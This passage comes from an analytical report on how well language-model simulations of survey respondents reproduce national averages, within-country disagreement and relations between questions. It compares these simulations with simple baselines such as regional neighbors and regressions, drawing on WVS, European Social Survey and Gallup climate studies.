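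An experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues gives better evidence of what causes such errors. With the original prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted that life satisfaction in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe was as high as in the United States or higher, after adjusting for personal circumstances. When the researchers added to the prompt that average satisfaction in sub-Saharan countries is usually lower than in most other regions, the errors in those four countries fell substantially but didn't disappear. Predictions for Latin America and for five other countries, including Germany and Japan, also changed, although the added fact didn't mention them. An organizer who corrects a model for one region would therefore have to test all the others again.

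Choosing a model from another part of the world may not help either. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compares Chinese and American models with survey participants on moral values and WVS questions, and finds that all the models answer more like the American participants. Chinese developers presumably train their models on more Chinese text, so if the amount of text were all that mattered, we would expect at least some of those models to lean the other way.

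The published averages leave out some of the countries that are hardest to simulate. The simulated Global Preference Survey excluded Morocco because the translation software didn't support Moroccan Arabic and earlier work had found GPT models unreliable in it. It also excluded Cambodia because a pilot with GPT-3.5 Turbo had produced many unusable answers. For other countries, the team simulated only people interviewed in the most common language, and kept only those for whom every model gave a usable answer. That left 288 of 1,000 respondents in Rwanda and 316 of 1,000 in South Africa. The averages therefore describe publics that are easier to simulate, and unconsulted countries are more likely to resemble the harder ones.

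### When the real surveys disagree

A poor match can have causes other than the simulation. *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors* (2026) compares how 41 or 42 countries rank in two sets of human answers, one from the Global Preference Survey and one from survey items chosen to capture the same traits.

| Trait | Rank correlation between the two human sources | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
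| Trust, nine items | 0.35 | 0.09 to 0.56 |
| Punishing unfairness | 0.42 | 0.17 to 0.59 |
| Patience, first item | −0.53 | −0.74 to −0.27 |
| Patience, second item | 0.39 | 0.09 to 0.63 |
| Risk-taking | −0.06 | −0.43 to 0.31 |
| Altruism | 0.03 | −0.31 to 0.35 |

Two items meant to measure patience rank the countries in roughly opposite ways, and for risk-taking and altruism the two sources are unrelated. A simulation that reproduced one source perfectly would not match the other on these traits. The items may be poor measures of the traits, in which case the problem is more with the labels than with the surveys. Either way, a model's score on "trust" or "patience" applies only to the particular questions used, so a result for trust in strangers doesn't show whether a model can estimate a country's trust in AI.

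### Older surveys and newer models

Every survey in these tests was finished before the simulations began, and most had been public for years. *EvalMORAAL* uses Pew data from 2013, and *SocioBench* uses survey data from 2012 to 2021. The models may have been trained on the published results, which could have raised their scores.

It is uncertain how much models benefit from having seen survey results in training. If exposure mattered a great deal, models might do better on surveys that had been public for longer. In *SocioBench*, GPT-4o beat random guessing by an average of 16.3 points on the five surveys from 2012 to 2016, and by 16.5 points on the five from 2017 to 2021. This is weak evidence because the subjects differ and even the newest survey may have been in GPT-4o's training text. Models also don't always use what they have probably read. Figures on life satisfaction in Africa are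 easy to find online, yet Claude's estimates for Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe were far off until the researchers put that information in the prompt.

Memory probably helps a model more when a prompt asks for the percentage of Moroccans who chose each option than when it asks the model to answer as a 42-year-old farmer. The national percentages may have been published, but there is no published figure for that farmer. Direct requests for national percentages are often more accurate than role-play, and some of that advantage in tests on old surveys could come from memory. To rule out memory, a test needs answers that people gave after the model's training ended or that nobody has published.

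The largest tests also used models that are now old:

| Test | Models |
|---|---|
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B |
| Simulated Global Preference Survey | Seven models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of them run a second time with English prompts only |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o and 13 open models, the newest being Qwen3 and Gemma 3 |
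| Vicario and colleagues | GPT-4o mini |
| Zewail's team | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, Llama, Gemini Pro |
| Mohammadi and colleagues | 20 models released between 2020 and 2025, including Claude 3 Opus and o1-preview |

Newer models do not always match surveys more closely. In *EvalMORAAL*, the pooled correlation rose from 0.70 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.85 for GPT-4 and 0.89 for GPT-4o. It then fell to 0.77 for o1-preview and 0.67 for o1-mini, the lowest of all 20 models, even though OpenAI built both o1 models to reason better. In the simulated Global Preference Survey, GPT-3.5 Turbo also did much better on trust than GPT-4o.

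Wedgwood and colleagues included the 2026 models GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in their tests, but in only 13 combinations of country and language. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans chose between pairs of life stories that differed in factors such as income and longevity. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. This result is encouraging, but it comes from the country that models represent best.

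### Why questions about AI may be harder

Answers to a question about AI should be harder to simulate than answers to a question about divorce, because few countries have past polls on how AI should behave and a model has to work from related material. In one experiment, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested how models do this by giving them made-up research linking two fictional traits to life satisfaction, such as hearing unicorn voices or having a dinosaur companion. One trait raised satisfaction and the other lowered it. They then asked the models about five phrases whose meaning lay between the two.

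For GPT, Gemma and Llama, the predictions moved smoothly from one end to the other as the wording changed, and they reversed when the researchers swapped the two effects. Claude's predictions hardly moved. So some models fill a gap by relying on similar wording. For a question about whether an AI may break a rule, they could draw on material about machines, rules or disobedience, and each might suggest a different national answer.

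Opinions on AI are also less settled. Nearly 12% of respondents in the provisional WVS wave had not heard of AI, but a persona prompt that offers only "yes" and "no" will still produce an opinion for them. Others have heard of AI but never considered whether a chatbot should refuse a legal request, and may answer differently a month later. No method can predict such answers well, so a fair test would compare a model's error with the difference between two rounds of the same survey.

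Developers also train chatbots on how an AI should behave, including when to follow rules, so a model's default answer is probably firmer on this subject than on most others. In Vicario and colleagues' results for fare dodging and bribery, the simulated answers were uniformly strict and hardly varied between countries. If the same thing happened with AI and rules, the simulated public of every country would oppose rule-breaking by AI almost unanimously, even though 28% of participants in Global Dialogues supported it when the AI expects a better result.

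Two things could make simulated answers about AI more accurate. In most countries, people who like science and technology tend to like AI, so information about a public's general attitude to technology gives a model some basis for estimating that public's views on AI. Recent text also contains a great deal about AI, although much of it presumably comes from the places that models already represent well.

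### A test built on answers about AI

The Collective Intelligence Project designed its Digital Twin Evaluation Framework to test models on questions of this kind. The test gives a model a group's profile, such as urban American women aged 18 to 25, and some of the group's real answers. In the organization's example, 70% of the group find an emotional bond with a pet completely acceptable, and 40% are neutral about a bond with a fictional character. The model must then predict what percentage of the group chose each option on a question whose results it has not seen, about how acceptable it is to form an emotional bond with an AI chatbot. The framework compares these predictions with the real percentages from Global Dialogues. It also tests whether a model's predictions improve when it gets more context about a group, and whether they are equally good for different groups.

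The post introducing the framework describes a pilot but gives no scores. The organization hopes to publish a leaderboard of models, and several features of the design will affect how to interpret one.

First, the scores depend on group size. An average country has about 18 respondents in a wave of Global Dialogues, and a group defined by country, sex, age and urban residence will often have fewer. If 20 people choose among four equally popular options, chance alone makes their percentages differ from the population's by about 15 points, measured by total variation distance, so even a perfect model would look about 15 points wrong. With 1,000 people, the difference is about 2 points. A difference between two models means little unless the groups are large or the scores are compared with this chance level.

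The example also gives the model answers to two questions very similar to the hidden one, from the same people in the same survey. For an unconsulted country, organizers have at best WVS answers on religion, trust and family, which are further from the subject. The most relevant score would come from a run in which the model sees only the profile, or the profile and the country's WVS answers. That score would probably be worse than the headline figure.

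Once the Collective Intelligence Project publishes a wave of Global Dialogues, developers can train on it, deliberately or not. A leaderboard that tests models released in different years against the same wave would favor the later ones. Testing each model only on waves collected after its training ended would avoid this. That is easier with Global Dialogues than with the WVS because Global Dialogues runs several rounds a year.

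### The Moral Machine with language models as players

The Moral Machine is the one large international dataset on what people want a machine to do, so it is a natural test for simulated publics. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* compares models' choices in the same dilemmas with overall human preferences, not country by country. Like people, the models favored sparing women and people who cross legally, but much more strongly. On physical fitness and social status they leaned the opposite way from people, with a stronger preference for protecting those who might be vulnerable. The paper also cites findings that models' moral biases differ between languages.

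These are the models' default choices, and simulated respondents start from them. A country label or a change of language would have to undo the exaggeration before differences between countries could show. For example, players in countries with weaker institutions are more tolerant of jaywalkers, but a model that punishes jaywalking heavily by default might show little of that tolerance for any country.

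To test this, a researcher could give a model the same dilemmas, naming a different country each time, and calculate the nine preferences for each country as Awad and colleagues did. The between-country correlation for each preference would show whether the model places countries in the right order, and the mean absolute error would show whether it exaggerates. The preference for sparing the young would be a good first test because it is much weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the Southern one, so a model that gave both clusters the same answer would miss a large difference.

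Even a close match with the Moral Machine's human answers would need careful interpretation. Its findings have been widely reported for years, so a model's training data may include the result that Eastern countries favor the young less. The human answers also came from self-selected volunteers, so a model that matched them perfectly would reproduce the views of a country's Moral Machine players, who could differ from its public as much as they differ from players elsewhere.

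## Whether simulated publics keep the disagreement within a country

A simulation can match a country's average answer exactly and still misrepresent how much its people disagree. Suppose a consultation asks people in two countries what a chatbot should do when a user wants help writing an argument against the country's main religion. They answer on a scale from 1 (always help) to 5 (always refuse), where 3 means helping but adding the other side's case.

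| Country | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0% | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0% | 3 | 0.45 |
| E | 45% | 5% | 0% | 5% | 45% | 3 | 1.92 |

In country D, 80% of people want a chatbot that helps and adds the other side's case, and the rest want something one step away from that. In country E, nobody chose that rule, and 90% of people want something two steps away. A developer there would do better to let users choose between two settings. If there has to be a single rule, the developer should at least know that about half the public will oppose it, whichever side it favors.

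A simulated public that nearly always answers 3 would match the average in both countries and point to the middle rule in each. The dispersion ratio shows that it misses most of the disagreement in E. If the simulated answers have a standard deviation of 0.45 in both countries, the ratio is 1 for D and 0.23 for E.

### A test in twelve countries

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, measured this ratio for five rich Western countries (Australia, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands and the United States) and seven others (Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria). The test used 10,000 pairs, each matching a real WVS respondent with one of six questions. The questions covered the importance of family, men as political leaders, confidence in religious institutions and in the government, and whether homosexuality and wife-beating are justifiable.

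For each pair, the model received a persona of about 60 words and returned one number. The persona gave the person's age, gender, country, religion, trust in others, involvement in community life and rough position on the two Inglehart-Welzel axes. Ziaei ran eleven models as released, plus five versions trained further on 15 other WVS questions.

The table shows one model at different stages of its training. The research institute AI2 made the Tulu 3 family of models by post-training Meta's Llama 3.1, and it released a version after each stage.

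| Stage | Exact matches | Dispersion ratio | Western countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base model, 70 billion parameters | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Tulu 3 after instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference training | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After a final stage of reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Preference-trained version, further trained on WVS answers | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

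Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests by showing it examples, removed half of the spread and added less than one point of accuracy. It also created a gap between the two groups of countries that the base model didn't have. But the base model's simulated people disagree more than real people do, and its answers for particular people were further off than those of any Tulu version.

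The last model in the table was the most accurate of the sixteen. It kept between 0.70 and 0.87 of the spread of answers in the Western countries, but only 0.16 in Ethiopia and 0.11 in Nigeria. Yet it matched 60.9% of the Nigerian answers and only 53.1% of the American ones, so by accuracy alone the simulation would seem to work better for Nigeria.

Accuracy is a weak test here because a crude rule does well on it. Giving everyone the most common overall answer to each question matches 52.6% of answers, about the same as GPT-4o's 52.8%. Only four of the sixteen models beat this rule, and three of those four had trained on WVS answers. Giving the most common answer in each country matches 63.2%, more than any model, although Ziaei calculated that figure from the test answers. Both rules give everyone in a country the same answer, so their dispersion ratio is 0.

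The clearest case is the question of whether a man may beat his wife, rated from 1 (never justifiable) to 10. The most accurate model answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents, and GPT-4o also gave everyone the same answer. Both models matched 79% of people. But the real Kenyan average is 3.44, with a standard deviation of 2.95, and the averages in Nigeria and Bangladesh are above 2. Ziaei attributes this to the models having learned the socially desirable answer and applying it to everyone.

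Some narrowing is unavoidable when a model gives one best answer per person, because people with identical personas disagree. Ziaei estimates that a predictor that knew the average answer for every persona would keep 0.31 of the spread. The model's answers for the Western countries kept about twice that share. Its answers for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya kept less than the equivalent estimates for those countries (0.31, 0.38 and 0.33), so they did not reproduce even the differences that the personas could explain.

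The overall ratio of 0.50 comes from only six questions and has a 95% interval of 0.39 to 0.62. The gap between Western and other countries was nearly absent in one model family, Qwen 3.5, so post-training doesn't always produce it.

### Why scoring accuracy favors the commonest answer

Suppose that 60% of the people who fit a persona would answer yes and 40% would answer no. If a model says yes with probability q, the share of people it matches is

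0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

Suppose 60% of a country's people would answer yes to a question and 40% would answer no, and a model simulating them says yes with probability q. The model matches a randomly chosen person with probability 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), which is highest when q is 1. A model trained to match as many people as possible therefore learns to say yes every time, and the 40% who would say no disappear from the simulated results.

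Preference training can push a model in the same direction. Ziaei trained the most accurate model on pairs of answers, in which a respondent's real answer counted as better than a different answer that someone else gave to the same question. In the example, yes would win 60% of these pairs. According to the standard formula for this method, which Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) restate in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, the best possible result of training is

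new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. A 60/40 win rate corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Ziaei set β to 0.05, so the odds of yes over no would be multiplied by e^8.1, which is about 3,300. Real training stops long before it gets there, but it pulls a modest majority toward near-unanimity.

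Rewarding popular answers fails for a similar reason. Ziaei trained a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, with a reward equal to each answer's frequency among real respondents divided by the frequency of the most common answer. In the example, yes would earn 1 and no would earn 0.67, so the model again does best by always answering yes. The dispersion ratio fell from 0.73 to 0.21. A model can gain by keeping minority answers only if some of its reward depends on the whole set of answers.

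### Why a higher temperature does not bring the minority back

At a temperature of 1, a model samples from the probabilities that training left it with, so if training has turned a 60/40 split into 97/3, sampling gives 97/3. Raising the temperature makes sampling more random, so it looks like a simple remedy. Sampling at temperature T raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1.

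At T = 2 the split would become about 85/15, but so would the split on a question where 97% of people really do agree. Temperature flattens the answers to every question by the same rule, regardless of which publics are divided or what their minorities believe.

Ziaei raised the temperature from 0 to 1 on two models. For the most accurate one, this changed 3.7% of the answers and raised the dispersion ratio from 0.50 to 0.51. For the other, it changed 7.1% of the answers and raised the ratio from 0.62 to 0.65, while the overall match with the human distributions stayed the same. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested higher temperatures in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. At 1.4, GPT-4 began to produce nonsense, but its answers still varied less in meaning than people's did.

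Changing the prompt has more effect. Ziaei asked GPT-4o to state the probability of each answer, then drew one answer per respondent from those probabilities. On the wife-beating question, the ratio rose from 0 to 1.02. On the importance of family, where nearly everyone agrees, it rose to 2.02, so the simulated public disagreed twice as much as the real one. Exact matches fell from 51.2% to 39.5%, though part of that drop comes from representing minorities. A milder change, asking for a random member of the population rather than a typical one, raised the ratio only from 0.61 to 0.68.

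A prompt in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) tells the model to be decisive because "humans rarely hover in the absolute middle of every scale". This instruction could help with country E but would do harm in country D.

Random answers can also add spread. Picking at random from a four-point scale produces a standard deviation of about 1.1, more than many real questions have. Ziaei replaced 5% of the most accurate model's answers with those of a weaker model, and the ratio rose from 0.51 to 0.62 overall and from 0.13 to 0.36 for Nigeria. Some of that gain is probably noise. A faithful simulation needs a good ratio, but a good ratio doesn't show that the simulated minority views match the real ones or that the right people hold them. Calibrating against real answers can restore the spread with better justification.

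### Where post-training narrows the answers

In Tulu 3 the loss came at instruction tuning, before any preference training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) found that the stage depends on the training data. It followed two versions of Olmo 3, an open model, from the same base. One learned from about 2.3 million worked answers written by only two other models, and lost 62% of the variety in its replies during instruction tuning. The other had a further round of training on broader sources, after which its variety was 38% below the base model's. Preference training then removed another 4 points from the first version and 23 from the second, leaving both with little more than a third of the original variety.

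The first version lost even more, 78%, on prompts from PRISM, which are often about contested values. Karouzos and his co-authors measured variety in free text, so the figures don't apply directly to survey answers. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, describe the same mechanism, in which fine-tuning data varies much less than the text a base model learns from and the model shifts toward that narrower data.

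Narrower answers help on some questions. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions on questions from 20 datasets. A prediction scored 0 if it was no better than giving every option an equal share, and 100 if it was perfect. Instruction tuning added up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone agreed. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and the base models did better on the most divided questions.

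Base models gained the advantage over tuned ones at about 0.8 on a scale of disagreement (normalized entropy) that runs from 0 for unanimity to 1 for equal shares. On a yes-or-no question, that is a split of about 24 to 76. In Global Dialogues, 28% supported letting an AI set rules aside. On a yes-or-no question, opinion would then be just divided enough to give a base model the advantage. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because Hu and colleagues read token probabilities from the base models but asked the tuned ones to state percentages.

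Researchers disagree about whether the standard training loss makes models understate how divided a public is. Ziaei, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argue that cross-entropy, the loss used to train models on text, favors the most likely answer. But if a model gives the majority answer probability q, its average loss on the 60/40 public is −0.6 ln(q) − 0.4 ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.6, the true share. Skobelev and colleagues prove more generally that a model whose loss is close enough to the minimum must also come close to the real amount of disagreement.

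Skobelev and colleagues then trained four small models on real answers from three surveys, including the WVS. Before training, three of the four gave the same answer twice more often than people did, by median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. With enough training data, all four ratios came close to 1. Ziaei's own model with this kind of training lost only a little spread, from 0.73 to 0.68. That test recorded only the model's most probable answers, so sampling might have shown more spread. The mathematics supports Skobelev and colleagues, but their remedy needs many real answers, which an unconsulted country doesn't have.

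### Relations between questions

Even a simulation that gets the spread of answers right on every question can be wrong about which answers go together. Suppose half of a public wants a chatbot to refuse political requests, and half wants it to report dangerous users to the police. If these are the same people, the public has a strict half and a permissive half. If the two views are unrelated, there are four groups of equal size, and half the public wants one restriction without the other. The percentages for each question are the same in both cases, but a developer who offers only a strict and a permissive setting would suit everyone in the first case and half the people in the second.

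*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, Association for Computational Linguistics, 2026) tested whether simulations get such relations right. It compared two ways of making a small model, Phi-3 Mini, answer for ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. One was a persona prompt, and the other was OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the model, each trained on posts from Reddit forums for one group. Each version answered 193 WVS questions 500 times.

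On single questions, OpinionGPT came closer to the real answers than the persona prompt did for eight of the ten groups. The team then calculated how strongly the answers to each pair of questions were related across the groups, and correlated the simulated pattern with the real one. The correlation was 0.09 for OpinionGPT and 0.158 for the persona prompt, compared with 0.999 between two random halves of the real respondents. When the team grouped questions by topic, OpinionGPT fell to −0.018, no better than chance, and the persona prompt rose to 0.24. So OpinionGPT was worse than the persona prompt at reproducing the relations between questions, and both did poorly.

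The result comes from one small model. Each correlation is also calculated from the averages of ten overlapping groups, so it mostly shows that the model gets the differences between groups wrong, and doesn't directly show how one person's answers fit together. Libovický examined individual simulated respondents and found the opposite fault, with opinions more tightly linked than in real people.

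### Groups as outsiders describe them

The answers that remain after narrowing may also reflect how outsiders imagine a group rather than what its members would say. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson asked 3,200 people in the United States open questions about their lives and opinions. Some wrote as members of a group, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. The researchers compared both kinds of answers with those of four models from 2023 told to speak as a member of the group.

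On questions about life in America, the models' answers for non-binary people and people with impaired vision were, on most measures, closer to the outsiders' imitations than to those groups' own answers. When GPT-4 was asked to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it wrote about not being able to see the crowds at the border. The effect nearly disappeared on tasks where identity made little difference to the answers, such as judging whether a message is offensive.

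The likely cause is that online text rarely states who wrote it, and when a text does name a group, the writer may well be an outsider. Replacing the group label with a typical name brought most of the models' answers for Black men and women closer to what members of those groups wrote, although some difference remained.

The models also understated the disagreement within groups. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically used only three of five possible positions. A model whose makers had removed moralizing examples from its training data had the same problem to a lesser degree, so safety training can't be the whole cause.

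The study covers only American groups, but its reasoning also applies to countries. "Answer as a Moroccan" resembles the labels it tested, and foreigners wrote much of the text that mentions Moroccans. Prompting in Arabic might have the same effect as using a person's name in place of a label, though translating prompts has had mixed results.

### When the lost spread matters less

On questions where nearly everyone agrees, such as the importance of family, the models in Ziaei's test lost most of the spread in answers but still matched about 90% of people.

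An organizer who only wants to rank countries by their average answers can also tolerate some flattening, because the averages don't change if each simulated public shrinks toward its own correct average. The country's name may be enough to produce a useful ranking, since adding it to a prompt can greatly improve the between-country correlation. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) also reports such a gain. As its title suggests, the signal comes from assumptions about the country, which can be useful for ranking even when the simulated individuals are wrong.

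This doesn't work for yes-or-no questions if the simulated people all give the majority answer. Publics that are 60% and 80% in favor would both come out at 100%, which would erase the ranking and the minority views. The same problem occurs on the ten-point wife-beating question, where a model that answers 1 for everyone can't place Kenya above Germany.

It is never safe to use these models to compare how divided two countries are, because they lose much more of the disagreement in some countries than in others. If Nigerians and Britons were equally divided on a question, and the most accurate model kept 0.11 of the spread in Nigerian answers and 0.87 of the spread in British answers, the British public would look about eight times as divided.

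## Neighboring countries and regressions against language models

An organizer who only needs a national average can choose between a cultural proxy and simulated respondents. Two studies from 2026 each tested both kinds of method on the same countries and against the same survey. One covers general social attitudes in Europe and the other covers beliefs about climate action in 125 countries, but neither covers attitudes toward AI.

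### Thirty European countries

*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, by Chuyao Wang of the London School of Economics, uses the latest round of the European Social Survey, which interviews probability samples in 30 countries. Wang picked 42 questions on topics such as trust, immigration, religion, health and happiness. She or he is not identified further here, so the paper's method is described by name: Wang turned 685 real respondents from each country into first-person descriptions with up to 20 details, including education, household income and political leaning. Two small open models, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, then answered every question as each respondent. Qwen did better, so Wang uses it as the reference.

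When Wang split the human respondents into random halves, the two halves ranked the countries almost identically, with a median correlation of 0.98. The real averages are therefore very precise, and nearly all of the mismatch between them and the simulated averages comes from the simulation.

Wang compared the simulation with two methods that use no language model. One averages the answers of the other countries in the same region. The other is a regression on region and income per person.

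| Method | Median between-country correlation | Median error, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen with the full profile | 0.44 | 0.180 |
| Qwen with the country's name and no personal details | 0.52 | not reported |
| Average of regional neighbors | 0.55 | 0.056 |
| Regression on region and income | 0.62 | 0.052 |

On a scale from 0 to 10, an error of 0.180 is 1.8 points and an error of 0.056 is about half a point. The neighbor average came closer than the full-profile simulation on 41 of the 42 questions. On ranking, the contest is much closer. Two identical runs of the simulation differed by about 0.06 in the correlation for a typical question, so the data can't separate the neighbors' 0.55 from the 0.52 that Qwen reached with the country's name. (Wang states that the neighbor average leaves out the country it is estimating but doesn't say so for the regression, so the last row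 may be somewhat flattering.)

Averaged over the questions, Qwen's simulated answers were too high in all 30 countries, by 0.36 points in Finland and 1.40 in Bulgaria. The differences between countries in its answers were also less than a third of their real size. Wang calculated that removing one constant error per question, the same for every country, would cut the median error by about 64%, to roughly 0.064. That is still no better than the neighbor average, and estimating these constants requires real answers from some of the countries.

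### What the country's name contributes

Wang added and removed prompt details to find out which ones mattered. With only gender, age and birth year, the median between-country correlation was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52. None of the richer profiles improved it consistently, and details about politics or household income tended to make the ranking worse.

Wang also replaced the country name in each respondent's profile with a wrong one and left the other details unchanged. On questions with an ordinary answer scale, the median correlation with the respondents' real country was 0.56 with the right name, 0.40 with no name and 0.34 with the wrong one. So Qwen's answers depend on which country the prompt names. The 0.40 is higher than it would be if the model had no information about where people lived, because the other details partly reveal the country. A simple classifier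 guessed the country correctly from profiles without the country name 29% of the time, against 3% by chance.

Wang concludes that the name triggers a single assumption about the country, which personal details don't change. The experiment can't show whether that assumption comes from survey results or from stereotypes, since a stereotype can also put countries in roughly the right order. People also share impressions of other nations' character, but Wang cites a study of 49 cultures in which those impressions didn't match measured personality traits.

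### Scales that reverse the ranking

For most questions, the prompt gave the answer scale only as numbers, such as "Scale: 1-5". On 13 of the 42 questions, the numbers run opposite to the wording, so 1 might mean strong agreement. A person being interviewed sees a card with labels, but the model has to guess which end is which.

Qwen ranked the countries backwards on 11 questions, 10 of which were among the 13. The worst was whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, where the correlation was −0.82 and Qwen rated the most accepting publics as the least accepting.

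Wang then reran 22 questions, more than half of them reversed, this time naming both ends of the scale in words. The median correlation rose from about 0.32 to 0.65, and the gap between ordinary and reversed questions almost disappeared. The effect was much the same with Llama. An organizer who simulates a country should therefore always label the scale in the prompt.

The result also weakens the case for using neighbors to rank countries, though not for using them to estimate the level of a country's answers, because the neighbor average beat a simulation that had about a quarter of the scales reversed. Wang doesn't report how the neighbor average did on the 22 questions, so a simulation with labeled scales might rank European countries at least as well as the neighbor average does.

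### How a pooled correlation of 0.82 arises

Wang also reports, as a warning, that pooling all 1,260 combinations of country and question gives a correlation of 0.82, although the median for a single question is only 0.44.

The difference comes from the answer scales. Twenty-three of the questions use a scale from 0 to 10, and the other 19 use scales of three to seven points. The average answer on a 0-to-10 scale will usually be a larger number than the average on a four-point scale, in every country and in any simulation that keeps to the scale.

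Suppose three countries rate their trust in the police at 5, 6 and 7 on average, on a scale from 0 to 10, and rate how hard it is to live on their income at 1.6, 1.9 and 2.2, on a scale from 1 to 4. A program that knows nothing about any country answers with the midpoints of the scales, 5 and 2.5. It can't rank the countries on either question because it gives them all the same answer, but when both questions are pooled, its answers have a correlation of 0.96 with the countries' averages.

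The same flaw affects correlations calculated within one country across many questions. On that measure Qwen scored between 0.69 in Bulgaria and 0.91 in Finland. These scores look good everywhere but are little help in judging whether Finns and Bulgarians differ. Putting every question on a common scale would remove the problem of scale length, but publics everywhere would still judge some things more harshly than others, which is the weakness behind the pooled 0.90 in *EvalMORAAL*. An organizer needs to see the full range of single-question correlations as well as the median.

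Correlations in Wang's study varied widely by question. They were about 0.80 for trust in the police, the legal system and parliament, but negative for questions on income, health and safety. Wang suggests, after the fact, that a model picks up what people publicly say about a country rather than what its residents report about themselves. For example, people comment far more on whether Italians trust their parliament than on whether they feel safe walking home after dark. In most countries, opinion on how AI should behave is so far more like feelings of safety, in that there is little commentary on it.

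### Beliefs about climate action in 125 countries

Powdthavee and Geiger used a harder question. The Gallup World Poll of 2021 and 2022 asked roughly 1,000 people in each country whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and then what share of other people in their country would. On average, respondents' guesses were 28.7 percentage points too low. Each method had to estimate a country's average guess.

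In the main comparison, the prompt listed a country's average age, education, religiosity, income, inequality and temperature, along with the share of people who said they themselves would pay. The prompt for Argentina, for example, stated that 62.2% were willing to give 1%. The statistical methods, linear regression and Lasso (a version of regression that shrinks weak predictors toward zero), used the same national figures. Both learned from 80% of the countries and were scored on the other 20%, over ten random splits.

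| Method | Full information, held-out countries | Country name only, all countries | Name and people's own willingness, all countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4.6 | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| Lasso | 4.7 | – | – |
| Linear regression | 4.8 | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.2 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.8 | 13.0 | 14.9 |

The figures are mean absolute errors in percentage points. Claude, Lasso and linear regression are effectively tied, because the uncertainty in each figure is far larger than the 0.2 points between them. The choice of model matters much more, since the worst model's error was three times the best model's.

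Extra information made GPT-4o mini less accurate. In the real data, a public's own willingness is by far the best predictor of what it believes about others, but people greatly underestimate others' willingness. GPT-4o mini and Gemini underestimated the average gap between the truth and the public's guess, at 15.4 and 14.2 points instead of 28.7. Their estimates of the public's guess were therefore about 13 and 14.5 points too high on average, which accounts for roughly all of their error. As with Qwen in Europe, most of the error was a single shift in the same direction everywhere.

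The best model's correlation of 0.77 compares the real gap between willingness and belief with the estimated gap. Both gaps use the real willingness figure, which can account for some of the agreement. Sharing that figure doesn't guarantee a high correlation, since Gemini's estimated gap used it too and the correlation was only 0.15.

### A baseline that is missing

Powdthavee and Geiger don't report the error from a baseline that gives every country the average of the others, but it can be roughly estimated from their results. Their regression explains 59% of the variance between countries, so its typical error is about √0.41, or 64%, of the baseline's. If an error of 4.8 points is 64% of the baseline's error, the baseline misses by about 7.5 points. If the regression does a little worse on held-out countries than on its own data, the baseline's error may be closer to 7.

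Claude, the best of the four models, had an error of 7.6 when given only the country's name. By this estimate, it predicted a country's answers no better than the average of the other countries' answers. Its predictions are still useful to an organizer who has no answers from other countries, because the model wasn't given any either.

The prompts may have made the models less accurate, because Powdthavee and Geiger told them to ignore any climate opinion statistics they remembered from training. An organizer would have no reason to do that. The instruction can't have worked perfectly, so Claude, Llama and Gemini may still have drawn on the survey's results, which came out in early 2024, before their training data reportedly end. GPT-4o mini's training data end in October 2023, and it missed by 9.0 points when given only the country's name, so a model can get that close without having seen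 the results. Memory of the results doesn't explain how the models ranked, because Gemini has the most recent training data and did worst.

Powdthavee and Geiger also swapped the country names, attaching a poor country's name to a rich country's data and vice versa, and the errors changed by less than a point. The name hardly matters when a prompt contains national figures, but it supplied nearly all of the signal in Wang's study, where the prompts contained none.

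All four models made larger errors in poorer countries and in countries with less internet use. National income accounted for 11% to 27% of the variation in error, depending on the model, and internet use for 8% to 24%. The study doesn't break down the regressions' errors by income or internet use, so it can't show whether a regression would be a safer choice for a poor country. A regression could easily have the same problem if it was fitted to data that included few poor countries.

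### What each method had to work with

In the European study, the simple methods estimated levels much more accurately than the language models did, while in the climate study the best language model matched them. Much of this difference comes from the information each method received.

| Study and method | Other countries' answers to the same question | The target country's own survey data | Other information |
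|---|---|---|---|
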